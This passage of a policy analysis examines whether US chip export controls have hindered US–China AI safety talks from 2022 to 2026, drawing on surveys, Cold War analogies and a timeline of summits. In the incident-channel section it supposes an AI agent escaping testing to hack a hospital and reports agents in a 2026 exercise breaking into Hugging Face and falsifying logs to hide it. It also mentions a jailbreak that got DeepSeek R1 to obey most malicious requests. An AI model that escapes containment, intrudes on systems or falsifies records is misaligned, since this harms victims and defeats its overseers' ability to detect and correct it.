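The suspicion has some basis in the history of the controls. The Cairo Review traces the idea of governing AI through chips to researchers who worried about AI safety. They first wanted to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, but in 2021 and 2022 the focus narrowed to China. Jack Clark helped write an influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and then co-founded Anthropic, which now campaigns for both AI safety and tighter chip controls. A Chinese official who hears an American talk about AI safety may reasonably wonder whether the American means testing models or withholding chips from China.

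Zilan Qian argues that Americans should stop calling export controls "AI safety" for this reason. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, recounts her stories of American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on the controls and assumed they would approve. The reply argues that the controls reduce danger because fewer people will have very powerful AI, but concedes that the controls also determine who those people are. It adds that different organisations handle controls and cooperation, so a Chinese company can build trust with a Western testing group that has nothing to do with chips.

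That separation is harder to maintain between governments. CAISI, which tests models, is in the same department as BIS, so a Chinese company that told CAISI how it trained a model would have to trust that the information wouldn't reach BIS.

Some American proposals also make it hard to separate AI safety from competition with China. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, argues that Washington should tighten the controls until Beijing is far enough behind to accept limits on AI. He presents this as the best route to long-term safety. A Chinese reader could easily take it as confirmation that safety limits are one more way to hold China back.

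### Supply chains as weapons

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in many magnets, motors and electronic parts. It also restricts other materials that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use, and on 3 December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. BIS had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory the day before, so the ban was almost certainly a response.

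The rare-earth restrictions of 2025 have more mixed origins. The Cairo Review counts the first round as retaliation for American controls, but the likelier trigger is the very high tariffs President Trump announced in April, two days before Beijing announced the restrictions. The October round is more clearly about export controls. On 29 September, BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which widened the blacklist. Ten days later, Beijing announced that some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese licence. This requirement closely resembled the American rule covering foreign products made with American technology.

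Many people in Washington considered the response out of proportion. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* explains that Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, instead ties it to the September rule. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures. Each had seen that the other would use a supply chain against it, and Beijing had also seen that doing so worked.

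On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims. Americans may doubt this explanation for the same reason that Chinese officials doubt the American explanation for chip controls. But the draft is fairly mild, because it exempts technology that is already public and people abroad could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

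The controls also give Chinese organisations a reason to hide their computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that China began to publish less about its supercomputers because announcements had led to American restrictions, and that owners of smuggled chips have even more reason for secrecy. The study's database covers only 10% to 20% of China's computing power. Acemoglu (2023) distinguishes mistrust, which is uncertainty about a rival's aims or abilities, from misperception, which comes from not seeing its actions clearly. Secrecy can turn misperception into mistrust. For example, an American analyst who finds a hidden data centre can't easily tell whether the owner is protecting smuggled chips or preparing to break an agreement.

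### What Chinese people tell pollsters

Surveys show that most Chinese people think the United States wants to hold their country back, but they don't show that chips in particular are the reason. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey of 2,000 people by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found that about 79% agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development. Respondents were more worried about losing access to technology than about the danger that safety cooperation would address. On a five-point scale of threats to China, they rated a technological blockade 3.28 on average, Taiwan 3.23, and advanced AI escaping human control 2.86.

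Only about 8% of the same respondents chose technological competition as the most important influence on relations with the United States, while 52% chose economic and trade interests. These categories overlap, because chip controls are also a trade dispute. The categories in the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* overlap in the same way. In late 2025, 73% of its respondents considered the United States a threat to China's security, up from 61% in the summer. Of those, 83% mentioned Taiwan and 80% mentioned economics and trade.

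In these surveys, hostility toward the United States coexists with support for cooperation. The Carter Center found that 68% of respondents saw a common interest in technological innovation. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that 83% of respondents did not regard the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment.

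Educated young people in China seem to regard AI mainly as an opportunity. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. People who think this probably see chip restrictions more as the loss of a benefit than as protection from a danger.

The surveys are limited evidence about diplomacy. Ordinary citizens don't negotiate agreements, and people in a one-party state may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Questions about friendship and containment also don't measure whether respondents expect Washington to cheat on a safety agreement.

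### Other causes of distrust

Chinese suspicion of arms control is much older than the chip rules. In 2020 Beijing refused to join nuclear arms talks, citing its much smaller arsenal (Panda, 2020, *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control*). The refusal partly reflected conflicting interests, since a limit at existing levels would have preserved the American advantage. But many Chinese strategists also regard American proposals as a trap to lock in that advantage, according to War on the Rocks. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military thinkers blame the Soviet Union's decline partly on concessions it made in arms talks. People with these views would probably distrust an American proposal to limit AI even if Nvidia could sell freely in China.

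Cyber operations give each side a reason to fear what the other would do with inside knowledge. American officials accuse China of breaking into critical infrastructure, an accusation Xi denied in Lima, and the Chinese government makes similar accusations against an unnamed country that is clearly the United States. The accusations now extend to AI products. Xiao (2026) recalls in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Washington has restricted Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power equipment.

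Distillation mainly feeds distrust on the American side. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry replied with accusations of double standards and "AI hegemonism". An American company that believes its rivals are copying its models will hesitate to tell them how it tests for dangerous abilities.

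Espionage cases have a similar effect on individual researchers. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips while working for Chinese firms. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that ran the 2025 survey, writes that Chinese and American researchers now have few chances to meet. Some fear that attending even a technical discussion could make it harder to travel later.

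Political language also affects trust. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, objects to American talk of "winning the AI race". An article in China-US Focus calls the loss of trust the most immediate constraint on cooperation, but attributes it to Washington's decision to treat AI as a security matter, which is a broader cause than chip controls. A president could change the language without changing the controls, or vice versa.

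### How to separate the causes

One approach is to compare what Beijing does after different kinds of American action.

| American action | Beijing's response |
|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan, August 2022 | ends climate talks |
| Arms sales to Taiwan, by July 2024 | suspends talks on nuclear arms control |
| Memory and equipment controls, December 2024 | bans exports of three metals |
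| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | extends rare-earth licensing |

In these cases Beijing responded to chip rules with trade measures and to disputes over Taiwan by cancelling talks. Four prominent cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but the chip rules of October 2023 also fit. A month after BIS issued them, Biden and Xi held the summit that led to the first official AI talks. The controls may still have made those talks less useful. According to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), Beijing said in its own summary that its delegation had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions.

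If the controls are the main cause of distrust, relations on AI should also improve when Washington loosens them. The two presidents agreed to a new AI dialogue in May 2026, four months after the H200 policy took effect, and AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* describes Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic. But the trade truce and the summit could explain this just as well. A change to the chip rules when little else was happening would be a clearer test.

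The kind of agreement Beijing refuses is also evidence of its reasons. An emergency contact line reveals very little, and the other side could do little harm by abusing it. If Beijing turned down even that, fear of exploitation would be an unlikely explanation. If it demanded H200 chips in return, it would be practising issue linkage, which doesn't require distrust.

It would also help to see whether China would accept AI inspectors from an international body but refuse American ones. If so, distrust of the United States would be the likely obstacle. China doesn't reject foreign inspection on principle, since international inspectors had made 701 visits to Chinese sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them to civilian factories, according to the State Council Information Office. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*,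 is pessimistic about early transparency on military AI because nuclear weapons and related technologies are so sensitive.

Survey experiments could isolate the effect of chip controls on public opinion. The Tsinghua researchers gave some respondents negative news about US–China trade and others neutral news, then asked them to rate the United States out of 100. The averages were 35 and 50, respectively. Researchers could give one group an article on chip controls and another an article on Taiwan, then ask both whether Washington would keep an agreement on AI.

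### Agreements under the Soviet embargo

From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). American policy in this period aimed to keep a lead of several years over the Soviet Union, according to Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, a discussion of a history of export controls. Jake Sullivan announced a similar aim for chips in 2022.

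The embargo was in force in 1963, when the two governments set up the Washington–Moscow hotline and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It was still in force in 1971, when they promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents. Holding back a rival's technology therefore doesn't make safety agreements impossible. McGuire points out that nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both sides. Fear of a shared disaster seems to have mattered more than any change in trade policy.

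The treaty also shows what kind of agreement can work despite distrust. It banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests were harder to tell apart from earthquakes, and the negotiators left them out because they couldn't agree on inspections inside each other's countries.

The comparison with chips is imperfect. The Soviet Union had lived with the embargo since the start of the Cold War, whereas Chinese companies had built their businesses on American chips before losing access to them. The test ban also limited nuclear testing, which CoCom didn't control. An agreement on AI might well limit computing power, which the United States is already trying to deny China, so Beijing would have more reason to see the agreement as an extension of the chip controls.

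The United States even helped the Soviet Union make its nuclear weapons safer during the embargo, by sharing know-how about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes this success partly to earlier contact between the two countries' experts, and suggests that a lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. The same concern applies to AI, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful to an army.

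### The end of the nuclear laboratory exchanges

In the 1990s, scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on ways to guard and count nuclear material and to verify arms control agreements. The exchanges ended amid the espionage charges in the Cox Report, which a US House committee published in May 1999. The report accused China of stealing design information for advanced American warheads, which Beijing denied.

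Export restrictions don't explain the timing, because the exchanges began and grew while the United States was banning arms sales to China, as it had since 1989. The espionage charges changed what American politicians believed China would do with access to the laboratories, which is distrust in Kydd's sense, even though the best-known prosecution, of a scientist at Los Alamos, largely collapsed the following year.

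China also had a grievance that month. On 7 May, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three people. The United States called the bombing an accident, but China suspended arms control consultations between the two countries. Official talks and technical exchanges broke down at almost the same time for different reasons, so addressing only one side's complaint would probably not have saved both.

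## What happened to US–China AI talks as the controls changed, 2022 to 2026

The record from 2022 to 2026 fits poorly with the idea that the chip controls block talks about AI. If they did, talks should stop or shrink when Washington tightens the controls and pick up when it loosens them. The steps in the table's last column are, in order, dialogue, incident warnings, shared testing practice, political commitments and verified limits.

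| Date | Change in the controls | State of AI talks | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | first broad controls | no official talks | none |
| October–November 2023 | wider controls | Bletchley declaration; agreement at Woodside to hold talks | dialogue, agreed |
| May 2024 | no major change | Geneva talks | dialogue |
| November–December 2024 | memory and equipment controls, 16 days after the Lima meeting | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | political commitment |
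| 2025 | several rules, most of them later dropped, reversed or postponed | no official session; promise in Busan to work together | none |
| January–May 2026 | H200 sales allowed | agreement in Beijing to restart talks | dialogue, agreed |
| September 2026 | no major change | AI discussed in New York; incident channel agreed in Washington | dialogue; incident warnings, on paper only |
| November 2026 | limits on remote access, three days before the summit | Shenzhen summit | political commitment, unwritten |

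The two governments held no official talks on AI before the controls began, so there is no earlier period to compare these years with.

### Bletchley and Woodside

BIS widened the controls on 17 October 2023. Two weeks later, at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park, China was still willing to sign a closing declaration that the United States also signed. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation among the risks the declaration covers. The declaration did not commit its signatories to anything specific.

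Biden and Xi met on 15 November at Woodside, near San Francisco, two days before those rules took effect. Xi complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology but agreed that experts from the two governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI.

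The two countries also agreed that month to reopen a military hotline. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing had suspended it in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, two months before the first broad chip controls. Officials made little use of the line after it reopened.

### The official accounts of Geneva

US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their countries' first official talks on AI. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the talks lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side. Both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer.

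American officials had set low expectations for the talks. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* quotes one as saying they would be an exchange of views on technical risks, without "any particular deliverables". The American side also planned to criticise China's military and civilian uses of AI. It ruled out negotiating over American technology restrictions, according to the South China Morning Post (2024).

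Each government then published its own summary. The American one, Watson's (2024) *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, described a "candid and constructive discussion" of how each country approaches AI safety. It didn't mention chips, but said the United States had called for safe and trustworthy systems, raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and asked to keep lines of communication open.

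The Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs reproduces in both languages, also describes an exchange on risks. In it, China calls for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI. Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that this could sideline the United States. China also objects to American restrictions in one sentence near the end. Geopolitechs translates the Chinese position as a "stern stance", while the English version on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), has "solemn position". The Chinese phrase is a diplomatic formula, so it is weak evidence of how heated the meeting was.

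Neither summary announced a second meeting. In August, an article in Project Syndicate concluded that both governments would continue to support dialogue only in words.

### What American participants said later

Later accounts describe a much less balanced conversation. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

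The harshest account of the Geneva talks is in The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), also published as *MAD problem*. Its unnamed sources say that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety at all until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. If that is accurate, the talks are the clearest case of the controls blocking discussion of safety.

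Accounts differ on this point, however. Both official summaries report an exchange of views on risk. Governments play down disagreements in such summaries, though, so a real refusal might not have appeared there. A delegation that calls a risk "academic" and changes the subject has at least heard the argument. The Chinese delegation included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator as well as diplomats, although a ministry can send someone with no technical training.

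The participants who have spoken by name are American. Seth Center, who led the State Department's side, gave his account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), an NPR interview. He found the Chinese officials professional and courteous, but thought they had chosen to seek geopolitical advantage. Like the others, he was describing a rival's motives, and American officials have an interest in blaming the Chinese side for talks that produced nothing.

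Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offers two other explanations. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thinks they found extreme risks a bit abstract, because China was focused on using AI in its economy rather than building systems that match human ability at every task.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If Beijing was withholding cooperation on safety to get chips, an offer of chips should have led it to negotiate. If its officials thought loss of control was science fiction, the same offer might have led them to attend talks politely but do little more. If they expected a trap, easing the controls might have helped somewhat, though their suspicion predated the controls.

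### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their first specific agreement on AI. Before Geneva, an American official had declined to say whether a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions was likely, and afterwards RSIS suggested such a pledge as a subject for later talks.

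Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal", because it proved that the two countries could agree on something about AI. The wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still process radar data or help officers judge whether a missile is on its way. It also includes no means of checking compliance. Both sides probably gave up little, since neither had announced any wish to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

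The Lima meeting suggests that The Economist's account of Geneva does not describe a fixed Chinese policy. Washington had not lifted the chip controls, and Xi criticised them at the meeting. If Beijing had made chips a condition for discussing AI safety in May, it had dropped that condition for at least one subject by November. BIS announced its controls on memory and chip-making equipment 16 days after the meeting.

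### The gap in 2025

The official dialogue then lapsed, shortly after the December 2024 controls and China's retaliatory ban on three metals. This sequence fits what critics of the controls would predict, but the American government also changed hands seven weeks after the controls, and Sullivan blames the new administration. He says he advised Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found that it wasn't particularly interested, because it favoured a hands-off approach to AI.

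Sullivan isn't a neutral witness to his successors' choices, but as late as May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. Many saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

The timing of the 2025 rule changes doesn't show whether the controls affected AI talks. Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May and agreed in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, but no AI talks followed. The next sign of progress came on 30 October in Busan, South Korea, where Trump and Xi agreed to "work together" on AI, according to The Economist. They also settled much of their trade dispute there, which probably did more to improve relations than anything BIS had done over the summer.

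Unofficial meetings went on throughout. The Economist mentions several dialogues, some of them secret, in recent years between technology executives and retired officials from the two countries. Participants complained that the meetings often didn't include the technical experts needed to agree on common standards.

### How Mythos brought AI back onto the agenda

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. Chinese state media were sceptical at first but later called its hacking abilities unprecedented. The Los Angeles Times attributes the return of AI diplomacy to alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

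Not everyone in China feared an accident. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists admired Mythos "to the point of despair" because they lacked the compute to match it. That reaction gives Beijing a reason to want limits on American models whether or not it worries about safety.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. AI hardly appeared in the official record, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned the contest over technology. But Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. The presidents did not formalise the dialogue until September, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore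 alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". Defenders of the controls make much the same argument.

Chip controls did not come up at the Beijing meeting, according to Trivium China (2026), a research firm. Two years earlier, Chinese officials had apparently talked about little else. Trivium's explanation is that the existing controls serve China's policy of self-reliance, so Beijing will tolerate them unless Washington suddenly makes them much stricter. Washington had also given Beijing less to complain about. Reuters reported during the summit that the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms (recounted in FDD, 2026).

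### Expert talks become trade talks

American officials hoped to hold at least one round of expert talks before Xi came to Washington in September. They wanted a working group whose members understood the technology and had the authority to negotiate. According to Newsit's Greek summary of an Economist article, the expert talks were repeatedly postponed, and the two sides finally made AI part of the trade talks between Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng.

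Chips were only one of several disputes that summer. In a call on 30 July, He expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures, according to TTNews (2026). A source familiar with the talks accused China of measures that restricted lawful business and were meant to deter American security actions, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

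Some of the American arguments for talking can't have reassured Beijing. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials recommend safety talks because the talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who suspect that the Americans come to collect intelligence could cite that argument as evidence.

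Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes candid exchanges on AI during economic and trade consultations. This was the first official discussion of AI risks since 2024, though not the meeting of specialists that the Americans had wanted. Bessent and He were also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths, which makes it easy to tie AI to those issues.

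### The September agreement

After the Washington summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The United States promised the next exchange by November, according to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

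China's foreign ministry confirmed the main points, so both governments have described this agreement in written statements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides also extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to finish a memorandum on preventing military crises. It covers tariffs, coal and rare earths, but mentions no concession on chips by either side.

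Trump was frank about the arrangement's limits, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice what most measurements suggest, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Bessent had cited the same lead in May as the reason talks were possible, so a lead can make a government confident enough to talk but still unwilling to share anything.

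Xi, by contrast, said that the two countries have the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He risks little by saying this while Chinese companies are behind, because any slowdown would mainly hold back the companies in the lead.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says that China trails but is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that competition this close makes cooperation hard. In his view, the size of the gap matters more than resentment over chips.

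### What the incident channel would need

Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing at an American company and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company has to notice and tell the US government. Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing and, if it is, reach someone there with the authority to act. That person has to judge whether the message is an honest warning or a cover story for an attack.

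Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard the first step can be. During a safety exercise, about 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. A company with false records may not know for some time that it has anything to report.

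By mid-November the governments had published very little about how the channel would operate. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

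A working line helps only if someone answers it. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that an alert system would be easy to set up but that the two countries may not use it well. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful, arguing that the channel requires both sides only to admit shared vulnerabilities, not to have strategic trust.

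The chip controls could still discourage some reports. A Chinese company reporting that its model had misbehaved in a Malaysian data centre might have to reveal where the model was running and on how many chips. Since November 2026, that information could also show American officials that the data centre's supplier lacked a required licence. The company would then have a good reason not to report the incident, and Beijing would have a reason not to ask about it. No such case is publicly known, and the problem wouldn't arise for models running on Chinese chips in China.

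### A new chip rule three days before Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent set out what the Americans wanted next, saying the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). This would have moved the talks to the third step, shared testing practice. China's published summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

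Six days later BIS issued its rule on remote access. China's foreign ministry responded the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who said that the rule broke with "common understandings" between the two sides and that China would take "necessary measures". The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two governments couldn't resolve the dispute. One available countermeasure was to let its suspension of the 2024 ban on three metals expire as scheduled later that month.

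Xi nevertheless received Trump with unusual warmth on 18 November, meeting him at the airport and hugging him. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, describes the welcome as a strategy. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the American administration and so had reason to protect their relationship with the president himself. She thought new limits on rare earths would destroy the truce.

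At their meeting the next day, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026). He also said the two sides should manage disagreements they couldn't settle immediately, probably with the chip rule in mind. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI. Beijing therefore threatened trade measures in response to the rule and kept talking about AI safety, as it had after earlier chip rules.

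William Yang of the International Crisis Group gave another reason for the warmth. Democrats had done well in the midterm elections, and he expected them to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress met in January. Beijing may have wanted to secure what it could before then.

### The unwritten promise on military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks. The same day, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and later of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", without giving details.

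Exactly what the two men promised is unclear because Bessent described it in different ways. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A Reuters report in The Straits Times gives a third version, that no major operation should be launched without a person involved.

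If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, he has kept the narrow promise, because a human launched the operation, but broken the broad one, because the drones decided whom to hit. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be easier to reconcile with the narrow promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will simply follow the machine's recommendation.

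In the same interview, Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead in AI and that proper chip restrictions would be in place. He saw no contradiction between this and the promise, and on this narrow subject there may not be one, since a country can ban fully automatic attacks and still withhold chips.

### The missing November session and the Miami summit

No public report shows that the AI dialogue held a separate session in November. The governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange they had promised. The Korea Times read the White House's wording that way in September, and Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. But he had described a technical exchange on testing, and a conversation between presidents does not replace that.

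If the experts didn't meet, the new chip rule is one possible reason, but the expert round planned for the summer had also slipped, two months before BIS issued the rule. There is no public sign that the incident channel is working. Military contacts have moved faster, and defence officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to work on crisis communication.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit near Miami in December. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that both confirmed the plan in September, but it mentions no AI agreement prepared for the meeting. The more pressing deadline is 10 January, when the trade truce expires.

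### How much of this the controls explain

No new control has clearly ended official AI talks. The two countries agreed to hold their first talks just after the 2023 rules, and Xi promised more cooperation on AI three days after the remote-access rule. The November case is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two sides had already agreed on the dialogue and the channel in September. It suggests that another rule needn't undo an existing agreement, but not that the two countries could have reached a substantive new one in those conditions.

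The effect of loosening the controls is harder to judge because so much else changed at the same time. Between the H200 decision and the Beijing summit, the trade truce held, the two presidents prepared a state visit, and Mythos frightened officials in both capitals. Any of these could have revived the talks without the H200 decision. Alarm over Mythos is the best-supported explanation, because people involved in the diplomacy cite it and it explains why the White House suddenly wanted AI talks after ignoring them for a year. But it doesn't explain why Beijing stopped pressing about chips, for which Trivium's account of Chinese self-reliance is a better explanation.

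The critics' more modest claim, that the controls keep cooperation shallow, fits the record better. Over three years, the two governments have held talks, made two promises that nobody can check, and announced a warning system that they have shown no public sign of building. They made these political commitments before either incident warnings or shared tests were operating, which suggests that such promises are easier to make than their place on the ladder implies.

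But other causes would produce the same shallow result. Trump says he doesn't want to share because America is ahead. Beijing has good reason to reject limits that would keep it behind, and some of its officials seem not to have taken the worst risks seriously in 2024. Center thinks more Chinese researchers now take them seriously, and that having several capable models has made China more confident.

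As far as outsiders can tell, the two governments have also never negotiated common tests or verified limits, so there is no public record of chips causing such talks to fail. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing practice would have been the first attempt at the third step, but it depended on the experts' session, which has not yet taken place.

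## Whether to keep, tighten or trade the controls to get a safety agreement

People in Washington who want a safety agreement with China disagree about how to use the chip controls to get one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, and the AI company Anthropic would tighten the controls first, then negotiate with a larger US lead. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, would loosen them in exchange for a safety pact. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment would keep chips out of the safety talks, whatever is decided about the controls elsewhere.

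### Tightening first

McGuire thinks that an effective agreement is out of reach for now. While Chinese leaders believe they can catch up, they will refuse limits that would stop them, and while they don't fear punishment, they have little reason to keep any limits they accept. Washington could give Beijing the chips it wants and hope for good behaviour, or wait for an AI disaster to frighten both sides as the Cuban missile crisis did. McGuire rejects both courses in favour of "maximum pressure", which means closing every loophole in the controls while holding talks confined to safety. His case has four steps:

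1. Chinese companies depend on American computing power, so closing the loopholes would stretch the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24.
2. Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a grave threat to their security.
3. They would want an agreement that put even modest limits on American AI, and would accept limits on their own to get it.
4. They would comply, because they would expect the United States to catch any cheating with its better models and to retaliate.

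The large increase in the first step is McGuire's own estimate. In ChinaTalk's model, stopping half of China's overseas rentals would delay its compute by only about six months. Adding 10 to 16 months to the lead in capability would probably also require much stricter action against smuggling and distillation.

The third step requires American leaders to accept limits on their own AI when they are far ahead, and McGuire says little about why they would. Anthropic's reason is that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give American companies and officials time to be careful. In a close race, it argues, companies in both countries would rush out models without proper testing, and governments would put off safety rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

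Anthropic cites the safety record of Chinese companies to show what is at stake. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of last year. CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these companies were already behind at the time. If being behind makes a company careless, a wider gap could make American models safer and Chinese ones more dangerous.

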